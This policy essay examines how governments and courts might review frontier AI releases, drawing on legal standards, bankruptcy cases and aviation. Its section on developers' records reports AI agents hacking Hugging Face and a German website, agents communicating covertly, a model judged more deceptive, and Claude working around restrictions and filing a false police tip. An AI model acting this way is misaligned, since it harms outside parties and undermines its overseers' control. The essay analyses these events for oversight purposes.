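The government has good reasons for some secrecy. If it had publicly described the Fable bypass before Anthropic fixed it, attackers could have copied it. Companies also have to trust the agency with unreleased models and trade secrets. And if a model can help anyone break into a hospital's computers, officials cannot spend months consulting the public before they act. An "is informed" letter avoids that delay.

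Informality also had some advantages. The government cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its preview, and a formal process with hearings might have taken longer. But these cases had the attention of cabinet secretaries and some of the world's most valuable companies. A small developer that submits a model in a busy month is unlikely to get as quick a review unless the government has a deadline.

Critics from opposing political camps object to the secrecy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it warns that a president could use a secret process to favour friends, for example by giving one political party early access before an election. The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes pre-approval of the kind that applies to new medicines, but thinks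 the present arrangement may be worse because a formal regulator has to give public reasons, follow rules set by Congress and allow appeals.

Both want Congress to legislate, and Anthropic's statement also supported a power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. The disagreement is mostly about how much the government should review, and much less about how.

The June order came ten days after the government promised a voluntary system, which weakens the argument that the secret framework imposes no hidden obligations because nobody has to follow it. OpenAI's cooperation does not prove that it felt threatened, since it also wanted a smooth launch. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and a company that wants this will treat requests as more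 than suggestions.

In September, 28 groups ranging from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that parts of it may need to stay confidential, but not its standards, requirements and structure. This distinction is sensible, because the companies at the August meeting already know those terms and keeping them secret mainly disadvantages their smaller rivals, their customers and Congress.

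Urgent cases require a different compromise, in which the government can act first but must explain its decision soon afterwards. The government would have to give the developer written reasons within two days of an emergency order, and the order could lapse after seven days unless a different official reviewed the evidence and renewed it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to set out its case against Fable by 14 June and persuade a second official to renew the order by 19 June.

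### Private auditors under the September accord

The accord of 29 September moves some of the checking from the government to the companies and outside auditors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

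National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and does not say what an auditor must test. Each company chooses its own auditor, so one that is too strict may not be hired again. With no standard to apply, an auditor can also approve weak controls without breaking any rule.

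The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's compliance review by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts at the end of December will have only a month before the first review, so the committee may have little independent evidence to consider.

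A reviewing body could make a developer's external audits more useful by asking for the auditor's full report with each submission and starting the review period only when the report arrives. It should also ask what else the auditor sells to the developer and who decided what to exclude from the audit.

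## Fairness to the people and firms affected

Deadlines, written reasons and appeals mainly protect the developer, because it is usually the only party outside the reviewing body that takes part in a review. The decision to approve or block a model also affects many other people, some of whom have no way to object.

### Who counts and what they can claim

Fairness can mean several things here. A right to be heard requires the decision-maker to listen to the people affected before deciding, or soon afterwards in an emergency, but the decision-maker may still decide against them. A right to equal treatment means that similar cases follow the same rules, so two hospitals might have the same chance of early access, though neither is guaranteed it. A right to compensation means payment for a loss, sometimes even when the decision was correct. For example, a government may take land for a road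 and pay the owner.

In the United States, the main groups have roughly these rights today:

| Affected party | To be heard | To equal treatment | To compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors and shareholders of an insolvent developer | Yes, in the bankruptcy court | Yes, among claims of the same class | From the sale proceeds, with shareholders last |
| Users whose data the company holds | Often only through an attorney general or a privacy ombudsman | Depends on their state's privacy law | Only with a legal claim, such as one over a data breach |
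| Customers that depend on the model | By suing, usually after the decision | Mostly what their contracts promise | Mostly what their contracts promise |
| Rival developers | In reviews of their own models | Hard to enforce while the criteria are secret | Only if someone broke competition law |
| Firms left out of early access | No established procedure | Hard to enforce while the criteria are secret | None |
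| Other governments | Through diplomacy, or their own laws if the developer does business there | None | None |
| People exposed to misuse | No established procedure | None | Only by suing after the harm, if they can prove who is liable |

These rights depend mostly on whether someone already had a contract or a financial claim, much less on how much they could lose. A lender owed $50,000 can object in a developer's bankruptcy, while a hospital that a misused model could shut down has no obvious right to take part in the case.

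Equal treatment of rival developers became an issue in June 2026. Nairametrics' *US lifts Anthropic ban, allows Mythos 5 access* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 comparable in capability to Mythos. Yet the government imposed restrictions on Anthropic's models by compulsory order and only requested them for OpenAI's. The difference may have been justified, since Fable was already public with a known bypass and Anthropic had refused to withdraw it, but without published criteria neither company could check whether it was.

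### Who should get early access

On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models* reports that approved companies no longer needed an export licence for foreign employees to use the model, while the restrictions still applied to everyone else. The list included federal agencies and national laboratories, according to Lau and colleagues, and many of its members already belonged to Anthropic's partner programme. An organisation that Anthropic had overlooked in April therefore had no obvious way onto the government's list in June.

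John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government picked these companies or why it excluded everyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers." He would presumably prefer that OpenAI choose its own customers, but a developer's private choice can be just as hard for a rejected firm to understand. De Mooy calls the list industrial policy without accountability, and warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

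It still makes sense to let some organisations go first, because a head start lets defenders repair the flaws that Mythos finds before attackers exploit them. If places are limited, they do the most good in organisations whose repairs protect other people. Suppose a company with 30 employees maintains software that runs in 2,000 hospitals. When it fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update is safer. A large bank that checks its own systems mostly protects itself and its customers. A list based on need could therefore put the small company first, even though the bank is much more likely to have contacts in government.

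Early users also gain a commercial advantage. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also help write the bank's next product, while the bank's competitors have to wait for access. Limiting early access to defensive work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, removes much of this advantage if someone checks the logs. It does little to reduce the advantage for security vendors, because they sell defensive work. A vendor with early access can find flaws that its rivals miss and use them to win customers. The rules should require vendors to report those flaws promptly to whoever maintains the software, and should give early access to competing vendors that meet the same standard.

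Published criteria could justify a list if they covered at least these points:

| Criterion | What it would require | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The applicant maintains or defends systems whose failure would hurt many people | Large firms describe ordinary business as critical |
| Security | The applicant can control its accounts, record how staff use the model and supervise contractors | Rules written for large firms exclude small ones that could meet the same goal more simply |
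| Public benefit | The applicant will share repairs and warnings with others at risk | Applicants make promises that nobody checks |
| Open application | Anyone can apply, and a rejected applicant gets reasons and can reapply | Officials fill most places before applications open |

The government could publish the criteria and the number of places for each type of organisation without naming every member, since attackers might target the accounts of known users. An inspector could check the names against the criteria.

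Few smaller firms have staff to prepare a security file, so they need more than permission to apply. A trade association could apply on behalf of a group of them, or a security company that already has access could test their software. The agency could also reserve some places for small maintainers. If more applicants qualify than it can admit, a lottery among those with similar scores would be fairer than choosing between them through more phone calls.

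However, the list can't expand to include every firm that complains. Every new member adds accounts that someone could steal, and the breach of Mythos Preview through a contractor happened when there were only about 50 partner organisations. If adding a firm would create more risk than benefit, that firm should at least receive any findings about its own systems.

### Governments outside the United States

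The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the June order cut off its access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order interrupted an ally's safety work on the models that had alarmed the US government. A better-drafted order would have exempted official testers.

The European Union waited longer for access. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European banks, software companies and governments could not use Mythos to test their defences, while Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase could. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems European banks rely on, findings that no European institution could see.

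Anthropic then offered a place to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The export order followed eleven days later. Even after Commerce lifted the order, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access. Techzine adds that the access is for defensive use only and does not include the newer Mythos 5.1.

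American policy was only part of the reason for the delay. Anthropic and the EU spent months negotiating the terms, and OpenAI had given ENISA its GPT-5.6-Cyber model earlier. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU would, if necessary, obtain access to Mythos through its AI Office's enforcement powers, which began in August, but few smaller countries could make such a threat credibly.

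An American agency may reasonably put American security first, but the same software runs in Europe and the United States, and an attack on a European bank can spread to the American banks it trades with. Sharing a finding is also much less risky than sharing the model. A reviewing body could leave foreign access to negotiation but require whoever finds a serious flaw to warn the software's maintainers, wherever they are based.

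### What customers lose when a model goes offline

When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, customers had no warning and no date for its return. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* draws the lesson that a firm should not let anything critical depend on one model. That is sensible, but a small company may struggle to pay for building and testing its product on two.

Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have barred them from Fable even if Anthropic had been able to keep the model online for Americans. On 23 June the company sued in federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and arguing that it could never recover the competitive position it was losing.

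MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under two statutes, one on export controls and one on economic emergencies, and broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime.

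The claim of an existential threat deserves some scepticism. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* notes that Fable had been public for little more than three days when it went offline. Legion could hardly have come to depend on it so quickly, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models.

No court decided the matter. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June and Legion dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported a week later in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

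Customers also had no known part in negotiating Fable's return, although the terms affect them. Anthropic agreed to report malicious use, according to Steptoe, and customers like Legion have to deal with the new filter's false alarms.

Before restricting a model that is already in use, a reviewing body should ask the developer how many customers depend on it, which of them provide essential services, and whether an older model could take over. If the danger allows even a day's notice, customers can save their work and switch. In an emergency they may get no notice, but the reviewing body should hear from them before it renews the restriction.

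Compensation is harder to justify. Compensating customers would make the public share the cost of its own protection, and would make officials consider that cost. But officials might then hesitate in a real emergency, and customers who expected compensation would have less reason to keep a backup. A reasonable compromise would be to cover direct expenses, such as the cost of moving to another model, when a later review finds that the agency had no adequate basis for its order.

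### When users' data needs an ombudsman

People whose data an insolvent company holds rarely appear in court themselves. Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code therefore sometimes requires a consumer privacy ombudsman. The rule applies if the company, while offering a product or service, told individuals that it would not transfer their personal information to unaffiliated parties, and that policy was in effect when the bankruptcy began. The company can then sell the information only in one of these cases:

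- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- The US Trustee has appointed an ombudsman, and the judge approves the sale after considering its circumstances and finding that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

In advising the judge, the ombudsman can examine the company's promises, the relevant laws, the costs and benefits for customers, and possible safeguards.

This protection has two gaps. A company whose policy allows a sale may avoid the requirement altogether, and the rule covers only what people disclose as consumers, which leaves out employees. *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* (Lowenthal and Black, 2026) describes how Google won an August auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, a failed American carrier, with a bid of $10 million. The data includes years of staff emails and chat messages, which Google wants to use to improve its AI models. Labour groups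 objected that the sale might include employees' personal information, but they had to raise the point themselves.

### The sale of 23andMe

The fullest recent test of the ombudsman's role was the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, which analyses DNA from customers' saliva. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Objection to Sale* (2025), the company had collected genetic data from more than 15 million people. Hackers had obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and people affected by that breach became the company's main creditors, so they had an interest in a high sale price as well as in privacy.

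In its bankruptcy, 23andMe first proposed to choose its own customer data representative. Texas and the US Trustee wanted an independent ombudsman with a wider role, and argued that some versions of the company's privacy policy might not permit a sale (Bauer 2025, *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*). The company agreed to an independent ombudsman in April, and the US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor.

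Seven bidders took part in the May auction, which opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with $256 million. The backup bidder, at $146 million, was TTAM, a new non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. TTAM then offered $305 million, 19% more than Regeneron's winning bid. A Canadian court applying *Soundair* might have refused to consider such a late offer, but here the bidders and the company agreed on rules for a final round, and Regeneron did not bid again.

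Richards filed his report of more than 200 pages two days before that round. He could not conclude with certainty that a sale would be consistent with the company's privacy promises or comply with state genetic-privacy laws. Customers had told him they had trouble deleting their accounts and those of dead relatives, according to The Record. He mainly recommended that the company get each customer's separate consent before transferring their data. Failing that, the buyer could hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed.

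Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025) criticised the report as "a conclusion searching for supporting facts." The firm argued that 23andMe could have sold itself a year earlier, outside bankruptcy, without any such proceeding. This is a fair complaint about inconsistent law, but it could equally be a reason to protect customers in ordinary mergers too.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected at first. By the end of the hearing, only California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah were still actively opposing the sale to TTAM. Judge Brian Walsh approved it on 27 June, though he agreed with the states on an important point of law in the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*.

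Walsh rejected the company's argument that a permissive privacy policy freed it from state laws on transferring personal data. But the company had arranged to move the data to a new subsidiary that it owned, then sell that subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that the state laws did not require fresh consent for a transfer within the same corporate group to keep the business running, and did not regulate a change in the group's ownership.

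He also declined to require consent on his own authority. Customers would deal with the same business, employees and privacy policy after the sale, and TTAM might refuse to complete the purchase if it lost everyone who failed to reply. The company could have reached the same result without customers' consent through a reorganisation plan. That would have cost perhaps $20 million, or about $1.50 for each of the 13 million remaining customers. It would have given them no extra privacy, because TTAM's additional promises did not apply to a reorganisation.

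Those promises became part of the deal that Walsh approved. TTAM agreed to:

- let customers delete their accounts and data, and leave medical research, in perpetuity;
- obey privacy laws even where a non-profit might be exempt;
- accept limits on future sales and mergers;
- keep personal information from insurance companies;
- offer two years of identity-theft monitoring.

TTAM also planned to set up an independent privacy board within 90 days of closing. At least two days before closing, customers were to get an email about their right to delete their data. About 1.9 million people had already deleted their accounts during the case.

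The decision is persuasive on its facts, but much of it depends on who the buyer was. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) argue in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* that the sale showed how incompletely existing laws protect genetic data, even though customers might be relieved to see familiar leadership. Walsh's argument from continuity would be much weaker for Character.AI's users, whose new owner takes over without most of the staff. His opinion also weakens one of the states' arguments in that case, because he read the duty to manage property according to state law as applying to running a business, not selling it. A Delaware judge does not have to follow him on either point.

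### Weighing the public against named claimants

A named claimant can usually tell a reviewing body exactly what they will lose from a decision. Members of the public may lose more in total, but each of them has too little at stake to hire a lawyer.

In an invented example, withdrawing a model would cost 400 business customers $50,000 each, or $20 million in total. Leaving it online would expose 10 million people to a 2% chance of losing $200 each to fraud. Their expected loss is $40 million, twice what the businesses would lose, but only $4 per person. With so little at stake for each of them, they would be unlikely to attend a hearing, while the businesses would come to object. A review body that decided by counting objections would therefore leave the model online, even though that would cause the larger expected loss.

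However, the public interest does not automatically take priority. If the chance of fraud were below 1%, withdrawal would cost more than it saved. Officials can also claim to protect the public without producing evidence, as the government did in its dispute with Anthropic over Fable. The body should require the same quality of evidence for a danger to millions of people as for a financial loss to one company, and state how uncertain each estimate is.

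Adding up losses makes sense for small sums of money but is a poor guide to serious injury, so the body should apply a safety threshold first, as it would before comparing bids. It should also give more weight to losses that nobody can repair, such as the disclosure of someone's medical history, than to losses a court can later compensate, such as a delay to a licensee.

People exposed to misuse need a representative, and the privacy ombudsman is a useful example. Richards, as ombudsman, could compare the sale with written promises and state laws, but a safety representative would often have neither, so independent technical advice would be more important. The representative could question the developer's witnesses, see confidential test results and propose conditions, but the reviewing body would still make the decision.

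The representative would also need money to gather evidence. Richards proposed detailed protections for customers who had died, such as letting relatives delete their data. Walsh thought the idea might well be in the heirs' interests, but the court had little information about the company's existing practice, and none of the states had pursued the issue in depth. He encouraged TTAM to consider the proposal but did not require it to do anything.

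## How far to defer to the developer

A representative can put the public's case, but the reviewing body still has to decide whose judgement to follow when the developer and its critics interpret the same evidence differently. The developer usually knows its model better than anyone else, but it also makes money from releasing or selling it. Courts face a similar mix of expertise and self-interest when they review decisions by company directors. They have developed several standards of review, which determine how closely a judge examines a decision.

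### Four standards of review

Delaware is the legal home of many large American companies, so its courts have had to refine these standards more than most. Laster (2026), in *B.E. Capital Management Fund LP v. Fund.com Inc*, a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, goes through them in deciding how far to trust a receiver. From most to least deferential, they are:

| Standard | When Delaware judges normally apply it | What the judge asks |
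|---|---|---|
| Business judgment | Directors with no personal stake make an ordinary business decision | Was the decision rational? |
| Enhanced scrutiny | A board sells the company, or nearly all its assets before dissolving it | Was the outcome within a reasonable range? |
| Entire fairness | The board lacked a disinterested, independent majority that acted carefully and in good faith | Can the directors prove that the process and the price were both fair? |
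| Fresh decision (lawyers say "de novo") | A receiver has decided a legal question or a creditor's claim | What is the right answer? |

Suppose a board approaches only a few buyers and sells a model for $700 million, and an expert witness thinks it was worth $800 million. Under the business judgment rule, the sale stands if the board had a sensible reason for it, such as a quick closing. Under enhanced scrutiny, the directors also have to explain why they approached so few buyers. If the directors had secretly invested in the buyer, they would have to prove that $700 million was fair. A judge deciding afresh would value the model without deferring to the board.

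These standards protect a company and its investors, so applying them to the safety of a release is an analogy. A judge would normally apply the business judgment rule to a shareholder's complaint about a launch date, but the shareholder chose to invest and can usually sell, while the people a misused model might injure never chose to take that risk. The analogy is still useful because it separates two reasons to defer to a decision-maker: that it knows more, and that it has nothing to gain from a bad decision.

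### Why a court trusts a disinterested receiver

Fund.com was a defunct company whose first receiver, Thomas Braziel, had misappropriated money. The court removed him and appointed a new receiver, who set out to sell the company's claims against a business in liquidation in New Zealand. The new receiver let Braziel bid. Another potential bidder, Peter Sheeran, asked the court to exclude Braziel.

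Sheeran had a reasonable point. Braziel had acquired the claims himself and knew things about them that were not in the files. Anyone who outbid him would have to wonder whether he had stopped because the claims were worth less than they looked. If that fear kept other bidders away, Braziel could buy the claims cheaply. But he might also be willing to pay more than anyone else, so excluding him could also lower the price.

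Laster left the choice to the receiver and required only that it be rational. The receiver was independent, had no stake in who won, and faced none of the pressures that lead judges to scrutinise directors more closely when they are selling their own company. Canadian judges give receivers similar deference under *Soundair*. Laster noted that when a decision falls outside the reasonable range, it is usually because of self-interest.

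A court may trust a receiver to design an auction, but it still decides legal questions and creditors' claims afresh unless the order appointing the receiver sets a different standard of review. A reviewing body could likewise state its standard in advance and vary it by issue.

A developer that wants to sell or release its own model has the expertise of a receiver but is not neutral. Its staff often own shares, and a delay may let a competitor launch first. The developer also runs most of the tests and decides which results to write up. A reviewing body can therefore rely on the developer's knowledge of the model but has much less reason to rely on its conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

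Directors in Delaware who have a conflict of interest can regain some deference from the courts by leaving the decision to colleagues with no stake in it. The board committees that six AI companies promised in September's accord do not remove the conflict over safety in the same way, because even a committee independent of the managers acts for the company, which profits from the release while outsiders carry much of the risk.

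Like the judges in *Soundair*, Laster could treat the asset as harmless no matter who bought it. Braziel, a proven wrongdoer, could bid because his cash had "the same purchasing power as anyone else's." If the asset were a frontier model, his history would be a reason to exclude him at any price.

### When a fresh decision is worth its cost

No agency can decide everything afresh, so it needs a way to choose. Let *d* be the chance that the developer approves a step that it should have refused, and *r* the chance that the same mistake also gets past a full review. Let *L* be the loss if the mistake goes through, and *C* the cost of the review, including delay. The agency should decide afresh when

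(*d* − *r*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer would wrongly approve 3% of releases and a full review would reduce this to 1%. If each mistake costs $10 billion, the review prevents an expected loss of 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. The review and the delay cost $150 million, so the agency should review. It should instead defer to the developer if a mistake costs less than $7.5 billion, or if the review reduces the chance of a mistake by less than 1.5 percentage points.

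The value of *r* depends heavily on how independently the reviewers work. A fall from 3% to 1% means they catch two-thirds of the developer's mistakes. If they only reread the developer's test results, they might catch a tenth, which would lower the risk to 2.7%. The review would then prevent just $30 million of expected loss for the same delay, so an expensive review that repeats the developer's work can be worse than no review.

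Reviewers also block some safe models by mistake. Suppose a full review has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a release that would have brought the public $1.5 billion in benefits. That adds $75 million to the expected cost of the review, bringing the total to $225 million, so the agency should now defer to the developer.

So far the choice has been between a full review and none, but enhanced scrutiny suggests something in between. In a partial review, the agency would check the developer's reasoning and repeat a few important tests. Suppose this costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a mistake from 3% to 2%. Leaving out wrongly blocked models, the net benefit of each option compared with deferring is:

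| Loss from a wrong approval | Partial review | Full review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$10 million | −$130 million | Defer |
| $10 billion | $80 million | $50 million | Partial review |
| $20 billion | $180 million | $250 million | Full review |

With these figures, a partial review is worth its cost if the loss exceeds $2 billion, and a full review is better above $13 billion. At $10 billion, a full review is still better than deferring, but a partial review is better than either.

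Once the agency has used the rule to settle who should decide, it still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If models became harder to understand, *d* might rise to 6% and *r* to 4%. The gap would still be two percentage points, so the case for a full review would be no stronger. But the expected loss remaining after the review would have risen from $100 million to $400 million, which might be a reason to refuse the release.

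### What nobody can yet measure

The developer's error rate is the hardest of the four inputs to estimate, because there are so few releases. If a company released 40 frontier models without a disaster, its true error rate could still be as high as 7.5%, by the same rule of three that applies to clean uses. It would need about 300 clean releases to lower that limit to 1%, and by then its methods and models would have changed many times. A clean release also doesn't prove the decision was right, since the company may have been lucky.

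Nobody knows the reviewers' error rate either, but a government could estimate part of it by giving reviewers a set of models, some with a dangerous behaviour planted by another team, and counting how many of those they caught. This has the same weakness as planting misuse attempts to test a developer's monitoring, but it would at least show whether a full review catches more than a partial one, which matters more to the rule than either error rate alone.

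The errors may also be growing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If so, a developer's good record with earlier models is weaker evidence about its next one.

Estimates of the loss from a future epidemic or cyberattack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The cost of delay is easier to estimate from sales forecasts and staff time, but the developer supplies most of those numbers and benefits if they are high. An agency that entered the available figures into the formula would have a fairly precise cost of delay that is probably too high, and guesses for the other three inputs. It is safer to use the formula to see which inputs matter, and to set general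 rules for each type of issue.

### The developers' record

The best recent evidence for trusting developers is that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because of problems it found in its own tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

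Anthropic has also accepted a delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

It is hard to tell how much these decisions cost. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it shelved the next version, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September although it was much harder to monitor than earlier models and had left some employees "deeply concerned." OpenAI held back the next version within a month of that launch, and an outsider would need the test results for both models to judge whether it had applied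 a consistent standard.

The evidence against deference comes mostly from what models did before release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the intrusion began in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI chose to run this test, and its containment failure harmed another company.

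A second incident raised doubts about disclosure. In May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it to post messages to one another. Irwin relays a September Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept it quiet.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites were run by US government agencies, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), called the two-month delay in detecting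 and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it published the cases and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was responsible, and it also suggests that the company had misjudged how safe it was to connect those tests to the internet. A reviewing body might have been happy to leave that kind of technical decision to the company's engineers.

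In these cases, developers did better at deciding whether to launch a product than at containing their tests or promptly reporting accidents. But the sample is small and far from random. A company has good reason to publicise its decision to hold a model back, but little reason to admit that it released one it should have held back. Outsiders also learn about many accidents from the developer, so a company that reports everything may look worse than one that stays silent. A reviewing body should give credit for prompt reporting and check independently for incidents that the developer left out.

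Pressure inside a company may affect its judgement too. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, one of whom believes it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. A dismissed employee's account is not proof, but an agency that relies on a developer's safety team should be able to speak to the team's members without their managers present.

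Anthropic's lobbying is similarly mixed evidence. In October, the press obtained a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei called for independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic sincerely worries about AI risk and also has a product to sell, so a reviewer can't infer from its reputation how it will judge a particular release.

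### What happened when aviation regulators deferred

The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking. It has too few engineers to examine every part, and the manufacturers know their designs best. The arrangement coincided with decades of improving safety, so deferring to a company with a commercial interest can work.

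Deferring to the developer failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. The House transportation committee found in its report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

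The FAA could reasonably have left the review of most of the aircraft to Boeing. Its mistake was to defer on a new system that could cause a crash while Boeing controlled the evidence. Reviewers of AI models should receive unfavourable results directly, before the developer's managers decide whether those results matter. Their job is also harder than the FAA's was, because experts may disagree about what a strange answer in an alignment test means, whereas an engineer who saw the ten-second result would have understood the danger at once.

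Congress may already be drawing on this experience. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act, notes that several of the draft's main provisions come from aviation safety.

### Who decides under current and proposed rules

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, three federal proposals that would reduce developers' discretion by different amounts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The two main laws already in force, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, leave the initial decision to the developer.

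| Law or proposal | Who judges whether the model is safe enough | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer, under a safety framework it writes and publishes | The developer. The state can seek penalties if the developer breaks the law |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, though the European Commission can run its own evaluation | The developer, or the Commission in some circumstances |
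| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with a licensed private verifier checking the largest companies | The developer, or the commerce secretary in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers test the model and the regulator decides | The regulator, whose approval every covered release would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, under standards that the government sets | The commerce secretary |

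SB 53 is the most deferential of these. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting may leave the public exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. This may be a good way to learn about risks, but a company that follows a weak framework and describes it honestly can still release its model. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, so it may want stronger powers.

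The EU's law starts from a similar position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on frontier AI regulation that focuses on companies adopting and publishing safety frameworks. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission before release. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers resemble enhanced scrutiny after release, so they work much better for hosted models than for weights that people have already downloaded.

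The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring in outside checkers earlier by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back bad news as Boeing did. The checks would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

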